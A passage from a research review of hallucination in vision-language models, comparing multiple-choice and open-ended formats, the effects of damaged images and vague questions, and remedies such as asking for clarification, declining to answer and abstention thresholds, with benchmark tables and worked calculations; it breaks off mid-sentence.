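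In those main results, 11 of the 12 models were more accurate with options. The exception, Gemma 3 12B, scored 46.9% on multiple-choice questions and 55.1% on open-ended ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse without options overall, but it did better without them when the prompt contained a false statement about an ordinary picture (64.6% without options, 59.6% with them). On the same questions, Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 85.4% with options to 56.0% without them.

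ReactBench gives more direct evidence that bad options can cause errors. For the altered rope, another question offered "thin and round", "truck", "oven" and "none of the above". "None of the above" was correct because the rope was now flat. Qwen3.5-27B got 41.0% of questions of this kind wrong, compared with 17.9% when the options included the correct description. LLaVA-1.6-7B got 99.8% wrong, up from 20.3%.

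The pictures and properties were the same, so the extra errors came from the change of options. Many models apparently choose a familiar description over "none of the above", even when that description contradicts the picture. A multiple-choice test that always lists the right answer would not reveal this weakness.

### Are multiple-choice scores more trustworthy?

The strongest argument for multiple choice is that it is easy to mark. A program can compare the chosen letter with the answer key, whereas an open-ended answer needs interpretation. Matching an open-ended answer against a list of accepted phrases, as VizWiz scoring does, can penalize good answers.

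Model judges handle varied wording better, but they make mistakes too. Wang and Li compared their judge, a Gemini model, with human annotators on 210 answers. The humans found hallucinations in 172 of these, and the judge caught all but one. It also flagged hallucinations in 34 of the 38 answers that the humans considered clean.

The judge's F1 score was still 0.907, but a judge that flagged every answer would have scored 0.901, because so few answers were clean. A judge can therefore get a high agreement score even if it can't recognize a good answer. The hallucination rates in the X-ray table come from the keyword program, which agreed with the humans much more closely.

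Yan and colleagues compared the reliability of several hallucination tests using 20 versions of nine open models, mostly from 2023. They reworded each test's questions and calculated the correlation between the models' scores before and after the rewording. They also had people check a sample of answers and calculated how well the test scores agreed with those judgements. A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement.

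| Test | Format and scoring | Agreement after rewording | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | Yes/no accuracy | 0.36 | 0.96 |
| AMBER, yes/no part | Yes/no accuracy | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| AMBER, descriptions | Share of absent objects | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| OpenCHAIR | Share of absent objects, without a fixed list | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| MMHal | Free answers graded by GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| GAVIE | Free answers graded by GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.79 |

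The yes/no scores agreed well with people's judgements but changed a lot when the researchers reworded the questions. A yes/no test can therefore record each answer correctly and still poorly indicate how often a model hallucinates. The scores for graded free answers changed less with rewording but agreed less well with people's judgements.

However, the researchers reworded the yes/no questions more drastically, turning them into negative questions with the opposite answer, while they only paraphrased the open-ended ones. Qwen-VL-7B's accuracy on POPE fell from 79.1% to 50.0%, and it answered "yes" to only 2.1% of the negative questions. Yan and colleagues attribute such results to a tendency to say "yes" or "no". But "no" is an ambiguous reply to a question such as "Is there no chair?", so difficulty with negation may explain some of the drop.

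Multiple-choice scores can change even when the wording stays the same. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven open models on five benchmarks. They varied the option labels (such as A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation after each label and the separator between options, which gave 48 equivalent formats. They also rotated the option order so that a preference for one position wouldn't affect the results.

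On A-OKVQA, a set of general-knowledge questions about pictures, LLaVA-OneVision scored 90.6% when the options were labelled "(A)" and separated by commas, but only 3.8% when the labels were changed to "(a)".

The model could still interpret the pictures. With the lower-case labels, only 4.4% of its replies were valid options, but about 87% of those were correct. Rosenthal and colleagues found that some models merge the bracket and letter into one token, so the letter never appears alone. They consider failures to follow instructions a minor factor overall, but unusable replies account for nearly all of this collapse. A low multiple-choice score can therefore include many errors unrelated to hallucination.

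Newer models were less sensitive to format, but it still affected them. On V*Bench, which tests the perception of small details, the accuracy of two smaller versions of GPT-5.2 varied by about four points across the 48 formats. A difference of two or three points between models on a multiple-choice test could easily be due to punctuation.

The format can also change which model looks better. Rosenthal and colleagues removed the options from three benchmarks and had a language model judge the open-ended answers. They compared the model rankings from the two formats using Kendall's tau, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Tau was 0.67 on V*Bench, 0.52 on a test with high-resolution pictures, and only 0.09 on A-OKVQA. At 0.09, two models rank in the same order under both formats only slightly more than half the time. Some of that disagreement may come from the judge, which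 the researchers didn't systematically check against people.

Marking open-ended answers more precisely can avoid some of these problems. Yan and colleagues built a test called HQH, with free-form questions about objects, their properties and the scene. They manually checked the questions and removed those with wrong reference answers. They then had a judge check whether the main answer matched the reference and count any additional false claims, rather than give an overall grade.

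HQH's scores correlated at 0.99 with scores from a reworded version and at 0.96 with human judgements. The researchers designed both the test and the criteria for evaluating it, so independent checks would be useful. The method separates a wrong answer to the question from a right answer with invented details, such as "a can of soup, best before March 2027". Yan and colleagues found both kinds of error in the models they tested. A multiple-choice test would miss the second kind because the model can't add details to the options.

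## Does an open-ended format make poor images and vague questions more harmful?

An open-ended format makes a poor photograph more harmful if the poor photograph raises hallucination more in open-ended answers than in closed-ended ones. This is called amplification, and the same definition applies to vague questions. A higher hallucination rate in open-ended answers isn't enough to show amplification, because models often hallucinate more in open-ended answers than in multiple choice even when the photograph is sharp.

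The evidence doesn't show that an open-ended format consistently makes poor images and vague questions more harmful. Damage to the image hurt open-ended answers more in some experiments and closed-ended answers more in others. The result can also change with the type of damage and how researchers count errors.

### Points, ratios and guessing

Suppose that a model hallucinates at these invented rates:

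| Format | Clear photographs | Poor photographs | Rise in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 10% | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Open-ended | 30% | 45% | 15 | 1.5 |

In percentage points, poor photographs do more harm in open-ended answers, and the amplification is:

(45 − 30) − (20 − 10) = 5 points

In relative terms, poor images and vague questions do more harm in multiple choice, where the hallucination rate doubles. The increase in percentage points is more useful to someone building an app, because it gives the number of extra hallucinations per 100 answers. Neither measure is clearly better for deciding whether the format changes how much blur affects a model.

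A poor image or vague question can raise the hallucination rate by more percentage points when answers are longer, even if the model is equally reliable about each detail in both formats. Suppose blur raises the chance that a claim is false from 1% to 2%. The share of answers with at least one false claim then rises by one point for one-claim answers, but from 18% to 33% for answers with 20 independent claims.

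Guessing causes the opposite problem, because lucky guesses hide some of the damage in a closed-ended test. *ChEF* (2023), a framework for testing vision-language models, therefore measures how corruption changes accuracy above the level of random guessing. One way to calculate this is:

share kept = (accuracy on poor images − chance) ÷ (accuracy on clear images − chance)

A model whose accuracy on yes/no questions falls from 90% to 70% has lost 20 points, which is half of its 40-point lead over guessing.

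### R-Bench

Most corruption benchmarks use only one answer format, so they can't show whether an open-ended format makes corruption more harmful. Rehman and Shafique, for example, used multiple choice throughout because free text adds variation that makes the effect of corruption harder to measure.

*R-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 495 multiple-choice questions, 495 short-answer questions and 495 captioning tasks, each with a clean and a damaged version of the picture, so the criticism in *CLEAR* (2026) that it has no clean counterparts is mistaken. The 33 kinds of damage include blur, noise and compression. For some kinds, the team retook the photograph with different lighting or camera settings.

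People can barely notice the damage to an image at low strength, but at high strength it can mislead them, for example about how many people are in the picture.

The table gives scores out of 100 at low and high strength. The first three rows come from Li and colleagues. The last three come from *Robust-R1* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a training method for damaged images and uses these three models as baselines. All six models date from 2024 or 2025.

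| Model | Multiple choice | Short answers | Captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.8 → 73.9 | 71.8 → 69.0 | 42.4 → 40.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 75.3 → 67.1 | 62.3 → 58.0 | 40.1 → 37.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 72.4 → 70.7 | 59.8 → 55.8 | 38.4 → 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.1 → 57.3 | 48.7 → 49.0 | 37.8 → 33.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.2 → 50.6 | 48.7 → 44.2 | 40.5 → 34.8 |
| InternVL-4B | 62.4 → 59.1 | 49.8 → 51.1 | 36.7 → 28.5 |

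Four of the six models lost the most points in multiple choice, and only InternVL-4B lost the most in captions, so open-ended answers did not simply amplify the harm. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, for example, lost 6.8 points in multiple choice, none in short answers and 4.5 in captions. Measured as a share of the low-strength score, however, its caption loss was slightly larger than its multiple-choice loss (12% against 11%).

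These differences are uncertain because each picture was damaged at only one strength, so the low and high scores come from different pictures, about 165 of each per format. Chance alone could easily produce a five-point difference in Qwen's multiple-choice score. The questions about the high-strength pictures may also have been harder to begin with, which would affect every model in the table.

The scores don't measure hallucination either. GPT-3.5 assigns them, following instructions on the project's code page, Q-Future's *R-Bench*. It grades a short answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it matches the correct answer, and grades a caption the same way against each point in a reference list.

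Suppose the list for a photograph is a red can, a counter and a window. A caption that mentions the can and the counter earns 4 of the 6 marks. Also mentioning a spoon that wasn't there probably wouldn't change the score, because no mark depends on the spoon. A falling caption score therefore mostly reflects points the model left out or got wrong.

### Hiding the picture behind masks and noise

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) report hallucination in *Seeing without Looking*. They applied the same image damage in both formats, but to different pictures. They tested seven open models: LLaVA-1.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, InternVL3-8B, Molmo-7B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. All are older than the strongest public models of December 2026.

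They began with an odd result on POPE, the yes/no test of whether an object is present. Deleting 75% of the image tokens lowered accuracy by only about 3% for two of the models. The image encoder may already have spread information from the deleted tokens to the others, so the researchers went on to damage the pictures themselves. They covered half or three-quarters of each picture in black, or mixed it with random noise:

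damaged picture = (1 − s) × original + s × noise

The paper calls this second treatment "blur", but it adds noise and doesn't smooth the picture. At s = 0.75, only a quarter of the original signal remains. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy on three closed-ended tests was:

| Test | Intact | Half masked | 75% masked | 50% noise | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE (yes/no) | 96% | 87% | 78% | 89% | 67% | 51% |
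| A-OKVQA (multiple choice) | 85% | 75% | 68% | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| MME (yes/no) | 85% | 78% | 73% | 79% | 76% | 53% |

Lan and colleagues argue that accuracy falls surprisingly little for such severe image damage, and that these tests therefore can't require much fine detail. This fits the MME results but fits POPE less well. Guessing scores 50% on POPE, and with 75% noise the models kept only 37% of their lead over guessing.

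To test open-ended answers, the researchers asked the same models to describe AMBER's pictures. The table shows the share of descriptions that mention at least one object that isn't in the picture.

| Model | Intact | Half masked | 75% masked | 50% noise | 75% noise | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35.6% | 54.4% | 38.1% | 32.0% | 34.5% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.8% | 45.7% | 33.8% | 28.2% | 26.7% | 95.5% |
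| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.9% | 36.7% | 30.1% | 25.5% | 26.6% | 5.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.7% | 31.7% | 33.5% | 30.5% | 31.4% | 64.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.7% | 34.2% | 22.1% | 28.2% | 33.6% | 99.9% |
| InternVL3-8B | 31.7% | 31.5% | 36.1% | 32.0% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Molmo-7B | 47.0% | 51.3% | 44.6% | 41.4% | 48.2% | 0.0% |

Lan and colleagues describe the changes as limited until the image is removed entirely. This is true of the average rates, which were between 31% and 41% for every kind of partial damage, compared with 33% for intact pictures. But Qwen3-VL-4B's rate rose by almost 19 points when half the picture was masked. Without any image, the rate rose sharply for four models and fell to almost zero for the other three. Those three also mentioned almost none of the objects in the missing pictures, so they may have declined to describe them.

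Masking 75% of a picture caused less hallucination than masking half, probably because the models mentioned fewer objects. On average, their descriptions covered 50% of the listed objects in intact pictures, 43% in half-masked ones and 36% in those with 75% masked. Meanwhile, the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose from 6.9% to 9.8% and then 10.3%. Each mention became less reliable, but there were fewer of them, so a hallucination rate that counts whole descriptions barely changed.

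AMBER also misses some hallucinations in damaged pictures because it checks answers against a list of the objects in the original. If a mask completely hides a towel but the model mentions one, AMBER counts the guess as correct.

### The same damage in yes/no answers

The fairest closed-ended comparison in the paper is how often models answered "yes" about an absent object. Lan and colleagues reported this for 300 POPE questions, about half of which concerned absent objects. Models could also answer "unknown". The table averages six models and leaves out Gemma, which behaved very differently. The yes/no column covers only definite answers.

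| Damage | False "yes" about an absent object | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 34.3% |
| Half masked | 1.2% | 41.9% |
| 75% masked | 3.5% | 36.0% |
| 50% noise | 5.2% | 31.6% |
| 75% noise | 8.2% | 33.5% |

The open-ended format seems to make half-masking more harmful, since hallucination rose by almost eight points in the descriptions and fell slightly in the yes/no answers. Heavy noise had the opposite effect, tripling the rate of false "yes" answers and leaving the rate in descriptions about the same. The claim that open-ended answers make poor images more harmful therefore doesn't hold for heavy noise.

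The comparison is rough because POPE and AMBER use different pictures, and a description contains many claims while a yes/no answer contains one. Each model also answered only about 150 questions about absent objects, so a rate of 1.2% is about two false answers per model.

Most of the accuracy lost on the yes/no questions came from models answering "no" about objects that were in the original image. With 75% of the image masked, LLaVA wrongly answered "yes" to 5% of the questions about absent objects and "no" to 39% of those about present ones. Counting every wrong answer as an invented object would greatly exaggerate the damage in the closed-ended format.

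Most models rarely chose the "unknown" option. With 75% of the picture masked, no model chose it for more than 9% of the questions. With 75% noise, Qwen3-VL-32B chose it for 81% of the questions and Gemma for 78%, but the other five ranged from 0% to 16%. When the researchers removed the picture altogether, only InternVL3-8B chose it, for 11% of the questions. LLaVA and the three sizes of Qwen3-VL answered "no" to every question, so they hallucinated nothing but did not indicate that the picture was missing.

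The rise in Gemma's false "yes" rate depends heavily on whether "unknown" answers are counted. Under 75% noise, Gemma answered every question with either "yes" or "unknown". For questions about absent objects, false "yes" answers rose from 12% to 100% of its definite answers, but only from about 12% to 18% of all its answers, including the unknowns.

Lan and colleagues also blacked out just the object named in the question. On POPE questions where the object was present, the models answered "yes" 96% of the time on average. The rate fell to 82% when black pixels covered the object exactly, and to 62% when a black box covered it and its immediate surroundings. Some of the "yes" answers after exact masking may have been reasonable, because the outline was still visible.

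In another test, the researchers used an image generator to replace the object with something unrelated. The six models still said the original object was there between 27% (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63% (LLaVA) of the time. Naming an object in a question can apparently prompt a hallucination that the model might not produce in a free description. As a partial check, the researchers asked which objects were in the picture and ranked every possible first token by its probability. The median rank of the original object's token fell from 85th to 458th when the object was replaced. This fits the idea that the model was less likely to name the missing object unprompted, but the researchers didn't let it write a full answer.

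### A second comparison with one model

Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization*, trained models to form similar internal representations of a picture when parts of it are missing. They then tested one of these models, a version of LLaVA-1.5, on damaged pictures. The closed-ended test was HallusionBench, which includes visual illusions, charts and maps, and the open-ended test was AMBER.

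| Damage | HallusionBench accuracy | Accuracy on question pairs | Descriptions with an absent object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7% | 39.1% | 28.2% |
| 30% masked | 45.3% | 23.7% | 30.2% |
| 60% masked | 42.2% | 22.7% | 35.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 42.6% | 22.9% | 39.0% |
| Cropping | 45.0% | 36.1% | 31.2% |
| Slight rotation | 48.0% | 37.5% | 30.1% |

Noise raised the hallucination rate in open-ended descriptions by 10.8 points and lowered overall accuracy on the closed-ended HallusionBench by 7.1 points, so the open-ended format appears to make noise more harmful. Masking 30% of the image showed the opposite pattern, raising the hallucination rate by 2.0 points and lowering accuracy by 4.4. If closed-ended performance is measured by accuracy on question pairs instead of overall accuracy, both noise and masking did more harm in the closed-ended format.

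Neither accuracy measure counts hallucinations. The overall score on clean pictures was about 50%, roughly what guessing would give if "yes" and "no" were equally common, so it had little room to fall on poorer pictures. The model was also trained on heavily masked pictures, so an ordinary model might react differently.

The noise result differs from that of Lan and colleagues, who found that mixing noise into AMBER's images barely changed LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate. The two teams used different versions of the model and added noise differently.

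### Answer options can make a vague question clear

Vague questions are harder to compare across formats because multiple-choice options can supply the missing information. For example, a user might show a model a sharp photograph of a soup can and ask, "What is this?" The options "tomato, lentil, chicken, mushroom" show that the user wants the flavour, while "can, jar, box, bag" show that they want the type of container. Without options, the model has to work out which one the user wants.

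Ambiguous questions have the same problem. Suppose two cans stand side by side and the user asks, "How much salt is in this?" If the multiple-choice options include the figure for only one can, the model can work out which can the question is about. If they include both figures but nothing like "it depends which can you mean", the model has to guess.

A model may do better with answer options because they make the question clearer. That improvement would be real, but it wouldn't show that writing a free answer makes the model invent more. The study of Korean forum questions made the questions explicit without offering options, but it scored only open-ended answers, so it can't compare the two formats.

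None of the studies discussed so far gave models the same ambiguous questions in both formats, but there are a few partial comparisons for questions that the picture can't answer. In the test with hidden objects in computer-generated rooms, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained about as often when given answer options as when replying with one word. That suggests format has little effect, but one-word replies leave no room for invented details.

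The false-premise questions in ReactBench allow another rough comparison. When Qwen3.5-27B answered in its own words, its error rate was 26 percentage points higher on these questions than on questions about an altered property. When it chose from options, the difference was less than one point. The open-ended format therefore seems to make false premises much more harmful for this model, but one of the options was that the object was missing, which may have helped it answer correctly. LLaVA-1.6-7B showed the opposite pattern, with a difference of 26 points in its own words and 48 points with options.

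*TUBench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) collected both a fixed answer and a written explanation for the same question. Some of its 2,354 questions are about photographs in which the necessary detail is hidden, too small or outside the frame. One asks whether everyone cutting a ribbon is wearing black shoes, but the shoes of three of the five people are out of sight. The possible answers for the photographs are "yes", "no" and "unanswerable".

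The best of the 28 models, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 69.2% accuracy at deciding whether questions were answerable. When people checked its explanations too, they found both the answer and the explanation correct in only 41% of cases. Hallucinations accounted for 58.5% of its faulty explanations. The 69.2% and 41% figures may cover different sets of questions, so the gap between them isn't an exact measure of how often a right answer came with a faulty explanation.

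A model can evidently choose "unanswerable" for a bad reason, and a test that records only the choice won't reveal it. But TUBench doesn't measure whether an open-ended format makes poor images and vague questions more harmful, because the model gave its choice and explanation together and the published comparison doesn't separate clear questions from unclear ones.

### An experiment that would measure amplification

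A direct test would vary the picture, the question and the answer format independently, and use every combination. This is a factorial experiment. With two versions of each, there are eight conditions. For the two cans of soup, the four combinations of picture and question would be:

| Photograph | Question | Good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp | "How much salt is in the left-hand can?" | The figure on its label |
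| Blurred | "How much salt is in the left-hand can?" | The label isn't readable |
| Sharp | "How much salt is in this?" | Both figures, or a question about which can |
| Blurred | "How much salt is in this?" | The labels aren't readable, and it isn't clear which can the user means |

Each combination would appear once with options and once without. The options would always be the figure for each can, a wrong figure, "it depends which can you mean", "the label isn't readable", and one that combines the last two. Researchers would also have to shuffle their order, since the position of the abstention option can determine whether a model uses it. The open-ended prompt should tell the model that it may abstain or ask which can the user means. Otherwise, only the version with options would make those replies look acceptable.

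A third format, in which the model sees the options but replies in its own words, would help to explain any difference. If showing the options were enough to reduce hallucination, the information in them would be responsible. If hallucination fell only when the model had to choose a letter, the restriction on its answer would be the more likely cause.

Markers have to apply the same rule in every condition. A specific figure for an unreadable label is a hallucination even if it happens to be right, so markers need to see the damaged picture. They should also record the answer to the question separately from any extra claims. If blur raised the rate of invented salt figures equally in both formats but also added invented brands and dates to the open-ended answers, the greater harm in the open-ended format would come from the extra claims.

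For each model, researchers would then calculate:

amplification = (open, poor − open, clear) − (closed, poor − closed, clear)

Each term is a hallucination rate. "Poor" means the blurred photograph in one calculation and the vague question in another. Publishing all eight rates would let readers calculate ratios as well as percentage-point differences. Readers could also check whether a blurred photograph and a vague question together increase hallucination by more than the sum of their separate effects.

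At the invented rates from the start of this section, such an experiment would need about 2,200 pictures per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the five-point amplification, if each condition used different pictures. With 165 per condition, about the number that R-Bench has for each format and strength, it could reliably detect only an amplification of about 18 points or more. Using the same pictures in every condition should reduce the number needed, because differences between pictures would largely cancel out.

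## Which changes to the image, the question or the model reduce hallucination?

Trying a remedy for hallucination also tests what causes it. If a model names the wrong soup from a blurred photograph but the right one from a sharp photograph, the blur contributed to the error. If it stops naming the soup in the blurred photograph once the prompt allows it to decline, the blur wasn't the only cause. But many researchers report only accuracy, which also rises when a model gets better at guessing.

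### A better photograph

The most direct remedy is to take another picture. A new picture can add evidence, as the second photograph of the Mucinex box did, while software can only use what the original recorded.

Blind participants in the study of varied descriptions by Chen and colleagues said they already retake photographs to check what a model told them. To guide them, a model would have to detect that a detail is missing, identify the cause, and give an instruction based on it. For a cropped label, it would also have to identify which edge of the picture cuts the label off in order to say which way to move the camera.

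The right instruction depends on what is wrong with the image. Moving closer, for example, helps when a detail is too small but makes cropping worse. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) built VAD-R, a test with 1,852 questions about ordinary photographs. Half of the questions are unanswerable, and He and Chen labeled why, sometimes giving more than one reason. The detail was too small or too low in resolution for 52% of the unanswerable questions, hidden for 44%, outside the frame for 11%, and in unreadable text for 11%.

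A model can also decline for the wrong reason. One method that He and Chen tested begins every refusal with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because" and has the model finish the sentence. With this method, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model from 2025, chose correctly between answering and declining 81.3% of the time, but both its choice and the content of its reply were right only 26.0% of the time. The failures include wrong answers to answerable questions as well as wrong reasons for declining. If a model cites glare that isn't in the picture, the refusal itself contains a hallucination and could lead the photographer to fix the wrong thing.

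### Reasoning about damage before answering

When nobody can retake a damaged photograph, a model can try to account for the damage. Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to do this with a method called Robust-R1. Before answering, the model describes the type and strength of the damage, how it affects the content, and what the undamaged picture would have shown.

The researchers took 10,000 training questions from A-OKVQA and damaged the pictures in 16 ways, including motion blur, a dirty lens, darkness and compression. GPT-4o wrote the example reasoning. The model learned to imitate it on a quarter of the data, then practised on the rest with two rewards. For a picture with one kind of damage, they are:

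damage reward = 1 − |reported strength − true strength|, or −1 if the type is wrong

length reward = 1 − |length − reference length| ÷ reference length

Suppose a picture has a blur strength of 0.8 and the reference reasoning is 200 tokens long. A model that outputs a blur strength of 0.6 and 150 tokens of reasoning receives 0.8 for the blur estimate and 0.75 for the length, a total of 1.55. Neither reward depends on whether the final answer or the model's description of the undamaged picture is correct.

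Tang and colleagues found that Robust-R1 scored higher on R-Bench than the models they compared it with, at low, medium and high levels of image damage. It also lost less accuracy than the others when they damaged the pictures in three general tests at 25%, 50% and 100% intensity. None of these results measures how often the model hallucinates. The gains under heavy damage are the hardest to interpret, because a right answer is more likely to be a guess when the picture shows less.

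Robust-R1 is a less direct test of what causes hallucination than it seems, because the researchers didn't repair the images or change the image encoder or connecting module during training. The language model received the same image tokens as before and learned to respond to them differently. It may have learned to use weak evidence it had previously ignored, or to make better guesses from context, but accuracy scores aren't enough to tell which.

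The training could also teach a model to state details that the picture doesn't support, because GPT-4o had the correct answer, along with the damaged picture and a description of the damage, when it wrote the account of the undamaged scene. If nobody could read a soup label, for example, GPT-4o could still write "lentil" as if the word were visible. A model that learns to do this scores better on accuracy tests whenever the invented details are right. The training for documents with hidden letters instead rewarded the model for leaving unrecoverable characters blank.

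Software that restores damaged images can also invent details. If it turns a smudge on a label into a crisp "tomato", the vision-language model receives no sign that the word was a guess. A fair test would damage images enough to remove a detail completely, then count how often the model's answers present that detail as fact with and without restoration.

### Training a model to ask

When a question is vague, the model can ask the user what they meant. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Ask*, built a dataset called ClearVQA for this purpose. They took clear questions with known answers and had GPT-4 make them ambiguous. One question was about an auction company that people can reach only through "the item featured in this photo", a laptop. In the ambiguous version, people can reach the company only "via this method". Other questions got a misleading typo,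 such as "beers" for "bears". Because the researchers kept the original questions, they knew what each imaginary user meant.

They trained two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023, as follows:

1. The model imitates short dialogues in which it asks a yes/no question, such as whether "this method" means the laptop, and answers after hearing "yes". The examples also include clear questions with direct answers.
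2. The model then learns from pairs of better and worse replies. For an ambiguous question, asking is better than answering. For a clear question, answering is better than asking.
3. In use, the model can ask up to three questions, and each reply becomes part of the input for its answer. If it still hasn't found the right meaning, the program discards the exchange and the model answers the original question.

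GPT-4 simulated the user, answering "yes" if the model's question meant the same as a reference question written for that example and "no" otherwise.

The larger trained model scored 31.6% on the ambiguous questions when it had to answer at once and 37.9% when it could first ask for clarification. Some of that gain may come from having more text about the image, since the model scored 33.3% when Jian and colleagues replaced the dialogue with a caption. Clarification still scored 4.6 points higher than the caption, so the ambiguity did cause some of the errors. The full effect is probably larger, because the model asked about only 54% of the ambiguous questions.

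Asking for clarification also raised the model's score on 400 ambiguous human-written questions, from 35.3% to 39.7%. The model asked for clarification on 41% of them.

A clarifying question can contain a hallucination, for example by asking whether the user means a bus that isn't in the image. Volunteers rated the trained model's questions much clearer than GPT-4o's but slightly less faithful to the image (1.65 against 1.79).

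### Deciding when to ask

Cao, Wen and Wang (2026), in *Clarify or Answer*, worked on questions whose missing information is outside the picture. A driver asks, "I am driving on the left lane. Is it allowed?", and the answer depends on the country. They split the job into three parts and used the same model for each:

- A controller decides whether to ask or answer. It learned from 186 questions with missing context and the same number of versions with the context filled in.
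- A second part writes the clarifying question. It learned by reinforcement learning, with rewards for a short question that targets the missing fact, doesn't just repeat the user's question, resembles a reference question, and gets a reply that changes the final answer.
- A third part answers, using the picture, the original question and any clarification.

The reward for changing the answer doesn't depend on whether the new answer is better. In the driver's case, the trained system asked whether the road was one-way or two-way. When told it was two-way, the system said that driving on the left wasn't allowed, which neither the photograph nor the reply supported.

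The published precision and recall also show how often the models ask for no reason. Both studies tested equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, which gives:

needless asking = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

| Model | Test questions | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | ClearVQA | 44% | 19% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, trained on ClearVQA | ClearVQA | 54% | 4% |
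| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | Missing context | 38% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on missing context | Missing context | 83% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | ClearVQA | 73% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on missing context | ClearVQA | 81% | 75% |

All these models are older than the strongest public ones of December 2026. The LLaVA model rarely asked for clarification needlessly, but it failed to ask about nearly half of the ambiguous questions. On missing context, training made Qwen ask more often whether or not it needed to. On ClearVQA, it asked almost as often about clear questions as about ambiguous ones, so it hadn't learned to recognize unclear questions in general. The LLaVA result may also overstate that model's ability, because GPT-4 wrote the ambiguous questions in both its training data and the test, and the model may have recognized them by their wording.

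Asking still seemed to improve Qwen's answers on ClearVQA. Its accuracy was 8.3% with simple prompting, 20.5% when it always asked, 34.5% with the trained controller, and 41.8% when the researchers told it which questions needed clarification. But GPT-4o played the user in this study too. It could see the picture and reply in its own words, so it sometimes gave the answer away. In one example, the user wants the 24-hour time shown on a 12-hour clock, which depends on whether it is morning. An untrained model repeated the question, GPT-4o replied that it was 10:20, and the model gave that as its answer.

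Neither study counted hallucinations, and a model that answers ambiguous questions more accurately doesn't necessarily hallucinate less. AQUA training and rewriting Korean forum questions to be explicit both improved answers in other ways far more than they reduced false statements about the image.

### Training a model to decline

If neither the image nor the user can supply the missing detail, the model should decline to answer. He and Chen asked 11 models the VAD-R questions without mentioning that they could decline. For each question, they then asked only for a yes or no on whether a viewer could reliably answer it from the image. The table shows five of the models. The newest are from 2026, but all are smaller or older than the strongest public models of December 2026.

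| Model | Declined unanswerable questions, ordinary prompt | Judged them unanswerable when asked | Judged answerable questions unanswerable when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 18.7% |

Both prompts used the same pictures, so missing detail alone doesn't explain why the models answered. The form of the question made a difference of 55 to 84 points. But asking about answerability mostly just made some models more likely to say "no". Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected nearly every unanswerable question, but also most of the answerable ones.

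He and Chen then trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to make the decision before writing anything else, with a method called Rep2Act. The model starts its reply with a single letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, followed by its reasoning and its answer or refusal. The letter depends on two probabilities. One comes from a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and the other from the model's own preference between the two letters:

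P(answerable) = 0.5 × P(classifier) + 0.5 × P(letter)

If the classifier gives 0.7 and the letters give 0.4, the result is 0.55, and the model answers. Training also penalizes reasoning and answers that fit the opposite letter equally well. Without this penalty, the model sometimes chose U and then answered anyway.

The test had 150 questions of each kind:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
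| Unanswerable questions that the model answered | 130 | 21 |
| Answerable questions that the model declined | 0 | 20 |

Training prevented 109 unsupported answers but caused 20 needless refusals. That is a good result when half the questions are unanswerable, but the share is lower for most people's photographs. If only 10% of 1,000 questions were unanswerable and the rates stayed the same, training would prevent about 73 unsupported answers and cause 120 needless refusals. The two numbers would be equal if about 15% of questions were unanswerable. In VizWiz the share was nearly 29%, so training would still prevent more unsupported answers than it caused needless refusals, if the model performed as well on blind people's photographs.

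The trained model's skill at deciding whether to answer or decline transferred poorly to other tests. It decided correctly 56.8% of the time on TUBench and 55.4% on UNK-VQA, a collection of questions that researchers made unanswerable by altering the picture or the wording. The untrained model scored 53.3% and 50.6%, and random guessing would score about 50%. Some of the large gain on VAD-R probably comes from how that test defines an unanswerable question.

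The wording of the training examples mattered too. The same model, trained on short answers and short refusals with no reasoning or decision letter, declined only 28% of the unanswerable questions, so adding refusals to the training data is apparently not enough by itself.

### How much must a model leave out to be reliable?

Every method of declining to answer has a threshold, and a stricter threshold removes more false claims but also more true ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *Look Again Before You Abstain*, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and 1,440 claims that an object was in a picture, half of them false.

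They scored each claim by how much it depended on the picture:

score = average log-probability of the claim's words with the picture − the same with a black image

Removing the picture should make a claim such as "there is a dog" much less probable if the model based it on the picture, but should change little if the claim comes from the language prior. The program outputs claims that score above a threshold and withholds the rest.

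To keep false claims to 5% of those it asserted, the program could assert only 18% of all claims. For every 100 claims, that works out as follows:

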